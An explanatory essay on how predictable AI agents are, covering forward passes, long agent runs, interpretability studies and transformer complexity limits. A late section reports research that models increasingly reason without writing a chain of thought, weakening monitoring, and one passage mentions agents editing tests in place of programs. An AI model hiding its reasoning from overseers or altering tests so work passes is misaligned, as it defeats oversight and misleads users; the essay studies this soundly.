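# Single Forward Passes, Long Runs and the Predictability of AI Agents

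## The claim and the terms it uses

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by repeatedly computing which fragment is likely to come next. It can write answers, essays and software this way. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to carry out a task over many steps. People who deploy agents and researchers who study their safety want to predict what agents will do.

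One view of how far an AI agent's behavior can be predicted has two parts. The first is that a single step of the model's computation, which produces one fragment of text, may have a compact description, meaning an account that is much shorter than the model and lets a person work out the step's result. The second is that a long run, in which the model takes thousands of these steps and acts on its surroundings in between, may be predictable only by simulation, which means running the model or a copy of it and seeing what happens.

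The physicist Stephen Wolfram came close to both halves of the claim in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* (2023). He argued that one pass through a neural network is too shallow to be unpredictable, but that feeding ChatGPT's output back into it might in a formal sense allow any computation. *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) ties agency to processes that one can predict only by simulating them, and *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) compares long stretches of generated text with a simple rule whose results look chaotic. The claim matters for safety because, if its second half holds in its strongest form, developers cannot rule out harmful conduct by analysing a model before release, and must put more effort into monitoring agents as they work and stopping them in time.

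### How a model produces text

Language models process text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words such as "pre" and "ing". GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, uses about 50,000 different tokens, as Wolfram explained in *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?* (2023).

A forward pass is one computation through all the model's layers. It first turns each token of the input into a list of numbers, 768 of them in GPT-2. Each layer combines these lists by multiplication and addition and passes new lists to the next layer. Attention, a component repeated throughout the model, carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the way the model processes a verb can depend on a noun many words before it. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for each possible next token. The numbers used as multipliers are the model's weights. Developers set them through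 training, in which the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. The GPT-3 network behind the first ChatGPT has 175 billion weights, so a compact description of it would have to be shorter than a list of 175 billion numbers.

Within a forward pass the numbers move in one direction only, and the pass has the same length however hard the question is: 12 attention blocks in GPT-2, 96 in GPT-3. With fixed weights and exact arithmetic, the same input always gives the same probabilities. If x₁, …, xₜ are the tokens so far, the model is a function f with

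p(next token | x₁, …, xₜ) = f(x₁, …, xₜ).

The software around the model then picks one token, in a way that depends on a setting called temperature. If the model's raw score for token i is zᵢ, the software picks that token with a probability proportional to exp(zᵢ/T), where T is the temperature. A low temperature favours the leading candidates, and at zero the software always takes the most probable token. Wolfram found that GPT-2 soon became confused and repetitive at zero, and that a temperature of 0.8 worked better for essays.

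The chosen token joins the input, and the model runs again on the longer text, a process called autoregressive generation. An answer of a thousand tokens takes about a thousand forward passes, and each pass depends on every token chosen before it.

The numbers inside a forward pass never loop back, so written text gives the model a place to keep intermediate results. Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* opens by comparing this to adding two 20-digit numbers, which most people cannot do by looking at them but can do column by column on paper. In 2022, researchers at Google showed that asking models for step-by-step solutions let them solve problems that had seemed beyond them. The text a model writes before its answer is its chain of thought, and later forward passes process it like any other input. Because sampling can produce many different chains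 from one question, *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the deterministic path through one forward pass with a reasoning model's whole distribution of possible trajectories.

### How an agent acts

An agent needs one more cycle, the agent loop. The model writes a request to use a tool, ordinary software carries out the request, and the result joins the input for the next round. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, includes a small example in which a user asks for a repair to failing tests in a file called auth.ts. (Tests are short programs that check whether other code does what it should.) The work takes four turns:

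1. The agent runs the tests, and three of them fail.
2. It reads auth.ts and the file that contains the tests.
3. It edits auth.ts and runs the tests again. All three pass.
4. It writes a closing message to the user and requests no further tools, which ends the loop.

One complete execution of this kind is a run, and the ordered record of it is a trajectory. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, write the trajectory of a run with K steps as

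τ = C₁ ⊕ G₁ ⊕ R₁ ⊕ G₂ ⊕ R₂ ⊕ … ⊕ G_K ⊕ R_K,

where C₁ is the initial prompt, each G is text that the model generated, each R is the environment's reply, and ⊕ means "followed by". The model did not produce the R terms, yet every later forward pass reads them. In the example they include the list of three failures and the contents of two files.

Runs in practice can be far longer. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent, which can make hundreds of tool calls before it answers the user. The main product of such a run is usually the changed code on the user's machine, and the closing message is a report on it.

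### Four sources of unpredictability

A developer about to start the agent on auth.ts may be unable to predict the repair for four reasons: random token choice, sensitivity to tiny differences, the lack of a computational shortcut, and replies from an environment that nobody controls. These need different remedies, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Random token choice is the most obvious source of variation between runs. At any temperature above zero, the software picks each token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. Suppose that the agent has read both files and the model gives a probability of 50% to a token that begins "the expiry check is wrong" and 45% to one that begins "the test is out of date". The first token would lead the agent to edit the program, and the second to edit the test. These choices are pseudorandom, however. The computer generates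 its random numbers from a starting value, called the seed, so a developer who fixes the seed can repeat the draws.

At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so one would expect identical runs. Runs can still diverge because tiny differences in the arithmetic can change which token is most probable. These differences arise because computers round their results, and the rounding depends on the order of the operations. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in AI hardware. Adding the two small numbers first gives a total of about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives a total of exactly 1, because each small number is lost to rounding when it is added separately. A forward pass contains billions of such operations. The paper also shows a question on which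 a model preferred "know" to "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one hardware configuration, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another, so the two configurations produced different sentences.

Users of a commercial service have little control over this. The provider's hardware processes several requests together as a batch, and the shape of the batch affects the order in which numbers are added. The same prompt can therefore yield different tokens when it is processed alone than when it is batched with other requests, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains.

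One changed token can affect whether an agent completes its task. Bjarnason and colleagues ran the model Qwen3-32B twice at temperature zero on a request to extend Django, a widely used toolkit for websites. The first 93 generated tokens were identical. At the 94th, one run continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run then searched a single file whose location it had assumed, and put its new code where it broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and completed the task. The researchers chose this pair as an illustration, so it shows that such a split can happen but not how often. Engineers can prevent such splits, at least on their own machines. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that a local model with a fixed seed, handling one request at a time, replays exactly.

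Now suppose the developer has fixed the seed, the hardware and the order of arithmetic, so that every run produces the same edit to auth.ts. Before the first run, the developer still does not know what the edit will be. A computational shortcut would be a method that finds the edit in substantially fewer steps than the run takes. If no shortcut exists, the process is what Wolfram calls computationally irreducible, and the developer has to carry out the computation or wait for the agent to do so. Nothing varies between runs in this case, so evidence that agents behave inconsistently cannot establish irreducibility.

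How often agents are in this position is an open question. A programmer could guess, without computing a forward pass, that the agent will begin by running the tests or opening the file. In March 2023, Wolfram thought that ChatGPT in practice did almost nothing but "quite shallow" computation, but ChatGPT was then a chatbot that did not yet work through hundreds of tool calls.

The remaining source is outside the model. When the agent runs the tests, the result may depend on a library that was updated an hour ago, a busy server, or a colleague who has just changed the same file. Sometimes the agent's own actions change what it later reads.

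This can prevent even a perfect copy of the model from predicting the run. Given the same input, a perfect copy produces the same tokens as the original. From the second turn on, though, the input includes the test results, which the copy can't generate. If the developer runs the copy first, the environment's replies may differ from those the original gets later. A single different reply gives the two models different inputs, and their actions may then differ too. If the copy instead waits for the replies the original receives, it is no longer predicting the run. The developer could also copy the environment, which is easy for a folder of files but impossible for a stock market or the person who will answer the agent's email.

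A run is easier to analyse after it has finished, because the replies can be recorded. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents software that saves what crosses each boundary between an agent's code and the model or a tool, then returns the saved replies when a developer repeats the run. Across 20 repetitions of six recorded failures, it reproduced every run identically. The tests used simulated replies instead of a live model, so they confirm only that the replay mechanism works, and only at boundaries the developer has marked. Such a record helps developers diagnose past failures, but it cannot supply replies that the environment has yet to give.

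Experimenters can also keep the environment fixed to study the model alone. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) uses ten simulated tools, including a calendar and a weather service, that always return the same output for the same input. Any difference between two runs then comes from the model's side, but the results leave out whatever variation a changing environment would add.

### Four things one might want to predict

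"Predictable" can mean several things when applied to an agent. Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, argues that prediction comes in grades and that computational irreducibility rules it out only at the highest standard of precision. For the agent working on auth.ts, it helps to distinguish four targets of prediction.

- The exact actions: which commands the agent will issue, in what order, and what it will write into the file. This is the most demanding target. As a rough illustration, a forecaster who is right about each token with an independent probability of 99.9% has a 37% chance of getting a thousand tokens right in sequence, and less than a 1% chance with five thousand.
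- The outcome of this run: whether the tests pass at the end. Many different trajectories can end in the same repair, so the outcome may be foreseeable when the route is not.
- The rate of a behaviour over many runs: how often agents of this kind repair such a fault, or how often they alter the test in place of the program.
- Whether a fixed limit is ever crossed: for instance, whether the agent ever deletes a file outside the project, in this run or any other.

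A rate can be steady while individual outcomes remain uncertain. Bjarnason and colleagues had the coding model DeepSWE-preview attempt 500 tasks ten times each. It solved 34.4% of them on average, with a standard deviation of only 1.5 percentage points across the ten passes through the tasks. They estimate that in five attempts per task, the model would solve 52.9% of the tasks at least once and 15.5% every time, so more than a third would have mixed results. An insurer could work with the average, but a customer with one urgent bug would learn much less from it.

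Learning the exact actions in a particular run requires simulating that run, but one can estimate a rate beforehand by running the agent on a sample of tasks, provided that later tasks and environments resemble those in the sample.

A behaviour with a low rate may still cross a limit over many runs. If it occurs once in ten thousand runs, a company that carries out a hundred thousand should expect about ten cases. Ordinary software can enforce some limits without any forecast of what the model will do. Anthropic, for example, lets developers block particular tools or cap the number of tool-using turns. With a cap of two, the agent in the example would stop before it edited anything, whatever tokens the model would have produced next. A rule against misleading the user in the closing message is much harder to enforce with software, which would first have to recognise a misleading message.

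### Short descriptions and fast predictions

The two halves of the claim concern different quantities, length and time. A description is compact if it takes little writing to determine a system's behaviour, and prediction is fast if it takes few steps to get from that description to a particular result. A system can have either property without the other.

Rule 30, a favourite example of Wolfram's, has a description of one sentence. It governs a row of cells, each black or white. A cell in the next row is black if its left neighbour is black or if at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour is black, but not if both conditions hold. Starting from one black cell, and with 1 for black and 0 for white, the first five rows are:

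```
    1
   111
  11001
 1101111
110010001
```

Anyone can use the rule to compute the next row, but it gives little idea of what the middle of the millionth row will look like. The obvious way to find out is to compute all the rows before it. It is easy to foresee, though, that each row will start one cell further left than the row above, always with a black cell, because the rule turns a white cell black when its left neighbour is white and its right neighbour is black. Wolfram calls such features "pockets of computational reducibility" and holds that every irreducible system contains them.

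Other systems combine description length and prediction speed differently. A counter that goes up by three at each step has a short description and is quick to predict, since its value after n steps is 3n. A telephone directory has a long description, because nothing shorter than the list determines all the numbers, but looking up one number is quick.

Suppose researchers found a compact description of the forward pass of an agent's model. Together with the rule for choosing tokens, the seed and the environment's replies, it would also describe the agent's entire run. A long run therefore needs hardly more description than a single step, apart from the environment's replies, which have to come from outside. But the work of applying the description grows with the length of the run, because it must be applied once for every token, and each application has to wait for the result of the one before.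 Researchers could therefore succeed completely with the first half of the claim without affecting the second half.

Whether that work has a shortcut depends on what the run computes. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) proves that existing models can, by chaining their outputs, compute anything an ordinary computer can given enough time and memory. This ability is called universal computation, and no general shortcut could cover every computation it includes. But the paper proves the same for models with random weights, which write gibberish, so little follows from universality alone about what a trained agent computes while it repairs auth.ts.

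Fast prediction does not require a compact description. A second neural network with billions of weights might learn to predict from an agent's first few actions whether the tests will pass. Its forecasts could be quick and accurate even if nobody had a compact description of either network.

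## Whether a single forward pass has a compact description

A forward pass might have no short description even though it has a fixed number of stages, because the weights used in those stages might be very hard to summarise. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. Only examining real networks can settle this. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use a network's weights and its activations, which are the numbers it produces along the way, to try to reconstruct how it computes its output. Their most complete successes are with very small networks.

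### A network that adds by rotating

In modular addition, numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. If the numbers run from 0 to 112, 100 + 20 gives 7, because 120 is 7 more than 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the type of network behind language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised those pairs and failed on the others. After about 10,000 rounds of training, it began to answer nearly all the others correctly too, so it must have acquired a general method.

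The researchers reconstructed the method from the weights. It uses five frequencies, wₖ = 2πk/113, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For inputs a and b it works as follows:

1. The first weights place each number on five circles. On circle k, the number a becomes the point with coordinates cos(wₖa) and sin(wₖa), so adding 1 to a moves the point by k/113 of a turn. The number b becomes a second point in the same way.
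2. Attention and a layer of 512 units, known as neurons, combine the two points into one at the angle wₖ(a + b). They do this through two identities from school trigonometry: cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa)cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa)sin(wₖb), and sin(wₖ(a + b)) = sin(wₖa)cos(wₖb) + cos(wₖa)sin(wₖb). A full turn brings a point back to its start, so the wrap-around at 113 needs no separate step.
3. For every candidate answer c from 0 to 112, the last weights turn the point back by the angle wₖc, which gives cos(wₖ(a + b − c)).
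4. The five cosines, one from each circle, add up to the score for c. The candidate with the highest score is the network's answer.

For 100 + 20, the candidate 7 gives an angle of a whole number of turns on every circle, so each cosine is 1 and the score is 5 if all five circles count equally. One circle would be enough to identify the right answer in exact arithmetic, but the margin would be tiny. On the circle for k = 14, the wrong answer 15 scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14 marks come to 112, one mark short of a full turn. The other four circles add only about 0.4, so the total for 15 is about 1.4.

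The network has about 226,000 weights, calculated from the dimensions in the paper. Its scores for every candidate on every input fill a table of 113 × 113 × 113, or about 1.4 million, numbers. The description is compact because a formula with five fitted coefficients, one for each circle, accounts for 95% of the variation in that table. "It adds modulo 113" is shorter and gives the right answers, but it would be equally true of a network that had memorised the whole addition table. The description with the circles also predicts the effects of tampering with the network. The network's loss, a measure of its error, rose significantly when Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the scores, and fell by 70% when they removed everything except those five.

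The simplified network did better than the real one, which is a reason for some caution because it means the description leaves out part of what the network does. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in a single frequency, and the other 79 did not. The clean formula never gives a wrong answer, so anyone who wanted to predict the real network's rare mistakes would have to study the part that the formula omits.

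Nanda and colleagues found broadly the same method in networks with other numbers of layers and other prime moduli, and *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports it in a recurrent network, a different design that reads its input one item at a time. But this use of frequencies is specific to modular addition, as *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) points out. Reconstructing the method also took a great deal of manual work for a network with a single task, and a language model has a vast number of tasks.

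### Measuring an explanation by the proof it supports

A figure such as 95% of the variation is an average, and it guarantees nothing about any particular input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed a stricter test, which is to turn the explanation into a mathematical proof about the model. Each of their proofs has two parts. The first is a procedure C that reads the weights of a model M and returns a number. The second is an argument that, whatever the weights,

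C(M) ≤ the accuracy of M over all inputs.

The researchers then measure the length of the proof and the tightness of the bound. They estimate length from the number of arithmetic operations in C, and tightness is the guaranteed accuracy divided by the true accuracy. A good explanation should allow a short proof with a tight bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method partly because it can grade an explanation regardless of how researchers found it.

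Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 one-layer transformers trained to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%. They all give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, then copy the number that receives the most. The table shows three of the proofs.

| Proof | What it relies on | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
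|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | No understanding; it runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | The model splits into separate parts, and the order of the numbers hardly matters | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | The whole mechanism, including the rise of attention with size | about 2 million | 70.2% |

Brute force applies prediction by simulation to a single pass. It works for inputs of four small numbers, but GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which gives about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token inputs. The cubic proof avoids most of the computation because if one of these models is right on certain simpler inputs, with at most three different numbers in each, it must also be right on the inputs with four. This modest amount of understanding makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than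 five percentage points.

The next step shortens the proof much less and weakens its guarantee much more. To go below the cubic proof, the researchers had to replace parts of the model with simpler versions, such as a rule that attention depends only on a number's size. Each replacement introduces a small error, and a proof has to allow for the errors combining in the most damaging way. The guaranteed accuracy was 70.2% with a technique for combining these errors more carefully, and 34.9% without it. Some cruder variants guaranteed almost no accuracy, although the models they described were just as accurate as before.

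Gross and colleagues regard this as the main obstacle to their approach. In one attempt, they simplified several sets of weights separately, and the worst-case error for the combination was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. The small errors did not build up in practice, but the researchers had no short explanation of why, and they suspect that none exists for many networks.

If Gross and colleagues are right, whether a compact description of a large model is useful depends on its purpose. They studied networks with one layer, whereas GPT-3 has 96, and errors could accumulate across them. A short description of such a model might be accurate on nearly every input even if no short proof could rule out exceptions. That could be good enough to forecast typical behaviour, but not to guarantee that the model never produces a certain output. Gross and colleagues suggest that future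 work might settle for estimating the typical case.

### One prompt in a large model

Researchers have mostly given up on explaining what a large model computes on all inputs at once, and instead study one prompt at a time. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), using attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. An attribution graph is a diagram of which internal concepts influenced which others as the model computed the next token.

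A single neuron in a large model usually responds to many unrelated things, so neurons make poor units of explanation. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for part of the model, with 30 million "features" of which only a few are active at any time. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as the state of Texas. For a given prompt, they run the original model, record where its attention goes, and hold that pattern fixed. They add correction terms wherever the substitute's numbers differ from the original's. They can then calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later one, discard the weak connections, and group similar features by hand.

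In one example, the researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". To check this, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features in the original model, and its output changed to "Sacramento". The model had computed the intermediate fact, that the state was Texas, within a single pass and without writing it down.

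Another graph showed how the model added 36 and 59. One group of features computed the sum's approximate size, another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. This mechanism is less tidy than the circles of modular addition. The model's own explanation was no help in finding it, because it described the school method of carrying the one.

The graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even their graphs cover only a small part of what the model computes. Because the method holds attention fixed, it cannot explain why the model attended to one word rather than another, which is sometimes the most important step. The correction terms represent computation the features miss. The graphs also leave out inactive features, although a model may refuse a request because some feature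 failed to activate.

Even a perfect attribution graph would describe only one pass on one prompt, which is not enough to support the claim about compact descriptions. By contrast, the account of modular addition covers all 12,769 inputs, and the proofs of Gross and colleagues cover all 16.8 million. Changing one word of the prompt may shift attention and activate different features, so the old graph may no longer apply. A separate graph for every possible prompt would take far more space than the weights. The graphs would add up to a compact description only if a limited set of mechanisms recurred across prompts and researchers could predict which ones a new prompt would activate. Some mechanisms do recur, but nobody has catalogued a large model's mechanisms and the prompts that activate them.

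The graph also cannot predict the pass it was made from, because one has to run the model on the prompt before drawing it, and by then the next token is already known. The graph can explain that token, and it may suggest how the model would respond to similar prompts. The inability to predict matters particularly for agents. An agent's input grows with every token and every reply from its tools, so almost every pass in a long run processes text that no model has processed before.

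### Models trained to be simple

Instead of disentangling a finished model, researchers can train one that is less tangled. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI forced nearly all of a model's weights to be zero during training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to follow. For simple Python coding tasks, the researchers then removed as much of the model as they could without spoiling its performance. The small set of connected parts that remained is called a circuit. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

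One task was to close quoted text with the same mark that opened it, single or double. In the sparse model, one neuron detects a quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. Attention then carries that information to the end of the text, where the model produces the matching mark. This description covers many passes because it applies to any quoted text. Another circuit estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging over the preceding text. The researchers predicted from this that a long list would dilute the average and make the model get the depth wrong, and it did. A short description thus predicted an error on untried inputs, which is what safety researchers would want from a description of a large model.

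Sparse models of this kind need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers had not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses less computation by starting from ordinary models with up to a billion weights. It removes all but a small fraction of their attention connections, with almost no loss in their ability to predict text. Having fewer connections makes a circuit easier to find, but researchers still have to work out what it does.

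These results show that training can produce forward passes with compact descriptions, at least in part and on simple tasks. They are weak evidence about commercial models, which nobody trained to be readable. In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team shifted its focus from fully explaining neural networks to safety work that can produce benefits within 18 months, as Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026).

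### Reasoning that leaves no text

Meanwhile, models are doing more within the passes that need explaining. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports on how easily people can oversee leading models. One test measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any working, based on the estimated time a strong competition student would need. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

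OpenAI's researchers looked for the causes. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, examined how several stages of a model's development affect its ability to reason without a chain of thought. They found that this ability improves as the perplexity of the base model falls. The base model is the one that results from the first and largest stage of training, on ordinary text. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts such text:

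perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)),

where N is the number of tokens and p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is exactly what the first stage of training aims for, so developers who improve their base models in the usual way should expect more unwritten reasoning as a by-product. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects further evidence for the link and calls on all leading developers to publish their figures, as OpenAI has done.

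Some of the difficulty seems to be moving from the loop back into the pass. Suppose a model once wrote a thousand tokens of working for a problem and now gives the answer at once. The run has shrunk from about a thousand passes to a handful, so it takes less compute to simulate and involves fewer random token choices. But a reader could have followed the thousand tokens, at least roughly, whereas an attribution graph would now have to recover the same work from the activations. A problem that takes a good student 40 minutes is also far more complicated than finding the capital of Texas.

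It is harder to say how much has moved, because the time a student takes is a poor measure of what happens in a network. A student may spend half an hour on approaches that fail, whereas a large network can pursue several at once or may have trained on a similar problem. A problem that takes a student a long time therefore may not require a long chain of steps that each depend on the one before. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that sufficiently long chains of this kind must still pass through the written text, because a pass has a limited number of layers. The British result is compatible with this, but it suggests that a chain must now be longer than before to need the text. Complexity theory gives more detail on where the limit lies.

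A model can also spread unwritten reasoning over several passes. Attention gives each new pass access to activations from earlier tokens, so the model can carry forward intermediate results that never appear in its text. Wenshuo Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, reviews experiments in which researchers could tell from a model's activations whether its answer would be correct before the text reached that point. In other experiments, researchers replaced the intermediate text with meaningless filler, and on some tasks the model kept much of the benefit of having written something. Wang concludes that researchers should by default study the internal states, since the text gives only a partial view of them. He allows for exceptions where a task forces the model to write out its steps, and many of the experiments do not separate the effect of internal states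 from that of extra computation. To the extent that he is right, both an account of single passes and a reader of the chain of thought would miss reasoning that spans many passes.

The distinction between a single pass and a loop may be becoming less clear. Wang, Low and colleagues found that some changes to a model's architecture also improve unwritten reasoning, and draganover cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. Such a model sends its activations through the same layers several times before it produces a token. Because it reuses its weights, it has fewer of them for the number of steps it takes, so a description that simply lists the weights is shorter. But like Rule 30, it applies the same rule repeatedly to its own results. Researchers who understood every layer would still have to work out what several rounds of those layers do together, even for a single token.

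## What complexity theory says about one step and many steps

Complexity theory is the part of computer science that studies how much time, memory and hardware a problem requires as its input grows. Theorists have used it to work out what a transformer can compute in one forward pass and how much a chain of thought adds. Their results are fairly precise about the limits of one pass, but less conclusive about whether anyone can predict the end of a long run without carrying it out.

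### The limit on a single pass

Theorists study a forward pass by comparing it with a circuit, a network of gates that each compute one bit (a 0 or a 1) from other bits. An AND gate gives 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate gives 1 if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its only input. A MAJORITY gate gives 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so depth measures how long a circuit takes, however many gates it has.

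TC0 is the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits of these gates can solve. For inputs of n bits, the number of gates may grow as fast as some fixed power of n, such as n³, and each gate may have any number of inputs, but the depth must be the same for a million bits as for ten. Many useful problems are in TC0, including the modular addition that Nanda and colleagues' small network performed with circles.

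A transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0 in one pass. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains how theorists prove this. They replace each part of a layer with a small circuit that gives the same result. The hardest part to replace is attention, which averages over all n tokens, but circuits with MAJORITY gates can compute such an average at a fixed depth. Since the number of layers does not grow with the input, the combined circuit also has a fixed depth.

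The proof assumes that the model stores its numbers with limited precision, usually with a number of bits that grows in proportion to log n, which is just enough to count the tokens and record their positions. Unlimited precision would let a model compute more, but no real hardware provides it. A fixed number of bits, such as 16, lowers the limit to AC0, a smaller class whose circuits have no MAJORITY gates. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved the AC0 limit in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. They consider fixed precision more realistic because real models use 16-bit or 32-bit numbers. But a model with fixed precision cannot spread its attention evenly over an ever longer text, so many theorists prefer the logarithmic assumption.

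### How written tokens add steps

A chain of thought avoids the limit because the model runs again for every token. Li and colleagues explain that without a chain of thought, the number of layers limits how many steps the model can compute in sequence, where each step depends on the one before. With T intermediate tokens, the maximum rises to about T steps, and T can grow with the size of the problem.

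The tokens also serve as memory. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows this with a transformer designed to imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation an ordinary one can. The machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. At each step, the rules use the machine's current state and the symbol under the head to determine what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next.

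A transformer has no tape. Instead, each token it generates records one step of the machine: the new state, the symbol written and the move. Before it can generate the next token, the transformer has to work out which symbol is now under the head. It does so as follows:

1. It combines all the moves so far to find the head's position.
2. It finds the most recent step at which the head was in that position.
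3. It reads the symbol that the machine wrote at that step.

Suppose the head has moved right, right and left. It is now one cell to the right of where it started. It was last there at the second step, so the cell holds whatever the machine wrote then.

The second of these operations requires a trick. Attention computes averages instead of sums, so at token i the model has the head's position x divided by i. Position 6 appears as 0.6 at the tenth token and as 0.3 at the twentieth, and a direct comparison would fail. Merrill and Sabharwal make use of layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales a list of numbers to a fixed length. The model forms the list (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i), and rescaling removes the i:

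φ(x) = (x, 1, −x, −1) / √(2x² + 2).

If the model multiplies two such lists entry by entry and adds up the products, the total is 1 when the two positions are equal and less than 1 when they differ. Attention can therefore pick out the matching steps.

This transformer needs one token for each step of the machine, so what it can compute depends on how many tokens it may write. The table combines Merrill and Sabharwal's results with later ones from Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey. P is the class of problems a Turing machine can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

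| Length of the chain of thought, for an input of length n | What a fixed-depth transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Logarithmic (in proportion to log n) | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Linear (in proportion to n) | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of states can compute in one reading of the input, but nothing that takes much more than n² steps |
| Polynomial (a fixed power of n) | Exactly the problems in P |
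| Unbounded | Anything that a Turing machine can compute |

Some of the positive results assume a slightly idealised form of attention, which is divided equally among the best-matching tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that a polynomial number of passes through a large model is probably impractical. If the number of passes is the cube of the input length, for example, an input of 1,000 tokens requires a billion passes.

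Many short chains cannot always replace one long chain. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman et al., 2025) studies a task in which a model receives the links of a network in random order and has to say which of two points is connected to a given starting point. One chain of polynomial length is enough to solve this. Under a standard conjecture about TC0, however, a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length does barely better than a coin toss. Each short chain stays within TC0, and counting the votes takes only a MAJORITY gate, so the whole procedure stays within TC0 too.

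The researchers also studied a simplified case in which the points form two separate paths, each L links long, and an algorithm can look up only one point's neighbours at a time. The algorithm can always find the answer with L − 1 look-ups, but with (L − 2)/2 or fewer, its chance of being right is exactly 50%. A developer who tries to predict a long run from thousands of short ones could be in the same position if the result depends on a sequence of steps that none of the short runs completes.

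### Composing permutations of five objects

A simple problem illustrates what a network with a fixed number of layers seems unable to compute. Five objects, A to E, stand in a row, and the task is to give their order after a list of instructions has been applied in sequence. Each instruction is a permutation written as five digits, one for each place in the new row, and each digit gives the previous position of the object now in that place. For example, 21345 swaps the first two objects and leaves the rest where they are.

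| Instruction | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 21345 | B A C D E |
| 51234 | E B A C D |
| 13254 | E A B D C |
| 34512 | B D C E A |

A model with a chain of thought can solve a list of any length by writing out the right-hand column, one row per instruction. Each new row depends only on the row before it and the next instruction, so each pass does the same small computation. There are only 120 possible rows, so each could be a single token.

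A model that has to answer at once must combine all the instructions within its layers. Counting how often each instruction occurs is not enough, because the order matters. For example, 21345 followed by 51234 gives E B A C D, but the reverse order gives A E B C D. Order also matters with three or four objects, but mathematicians can break those permutations into a few stages that behave like addition, and circuits of fixed depth can handle each stage. Five is the smallest number of objects for which no such breakdown exists.

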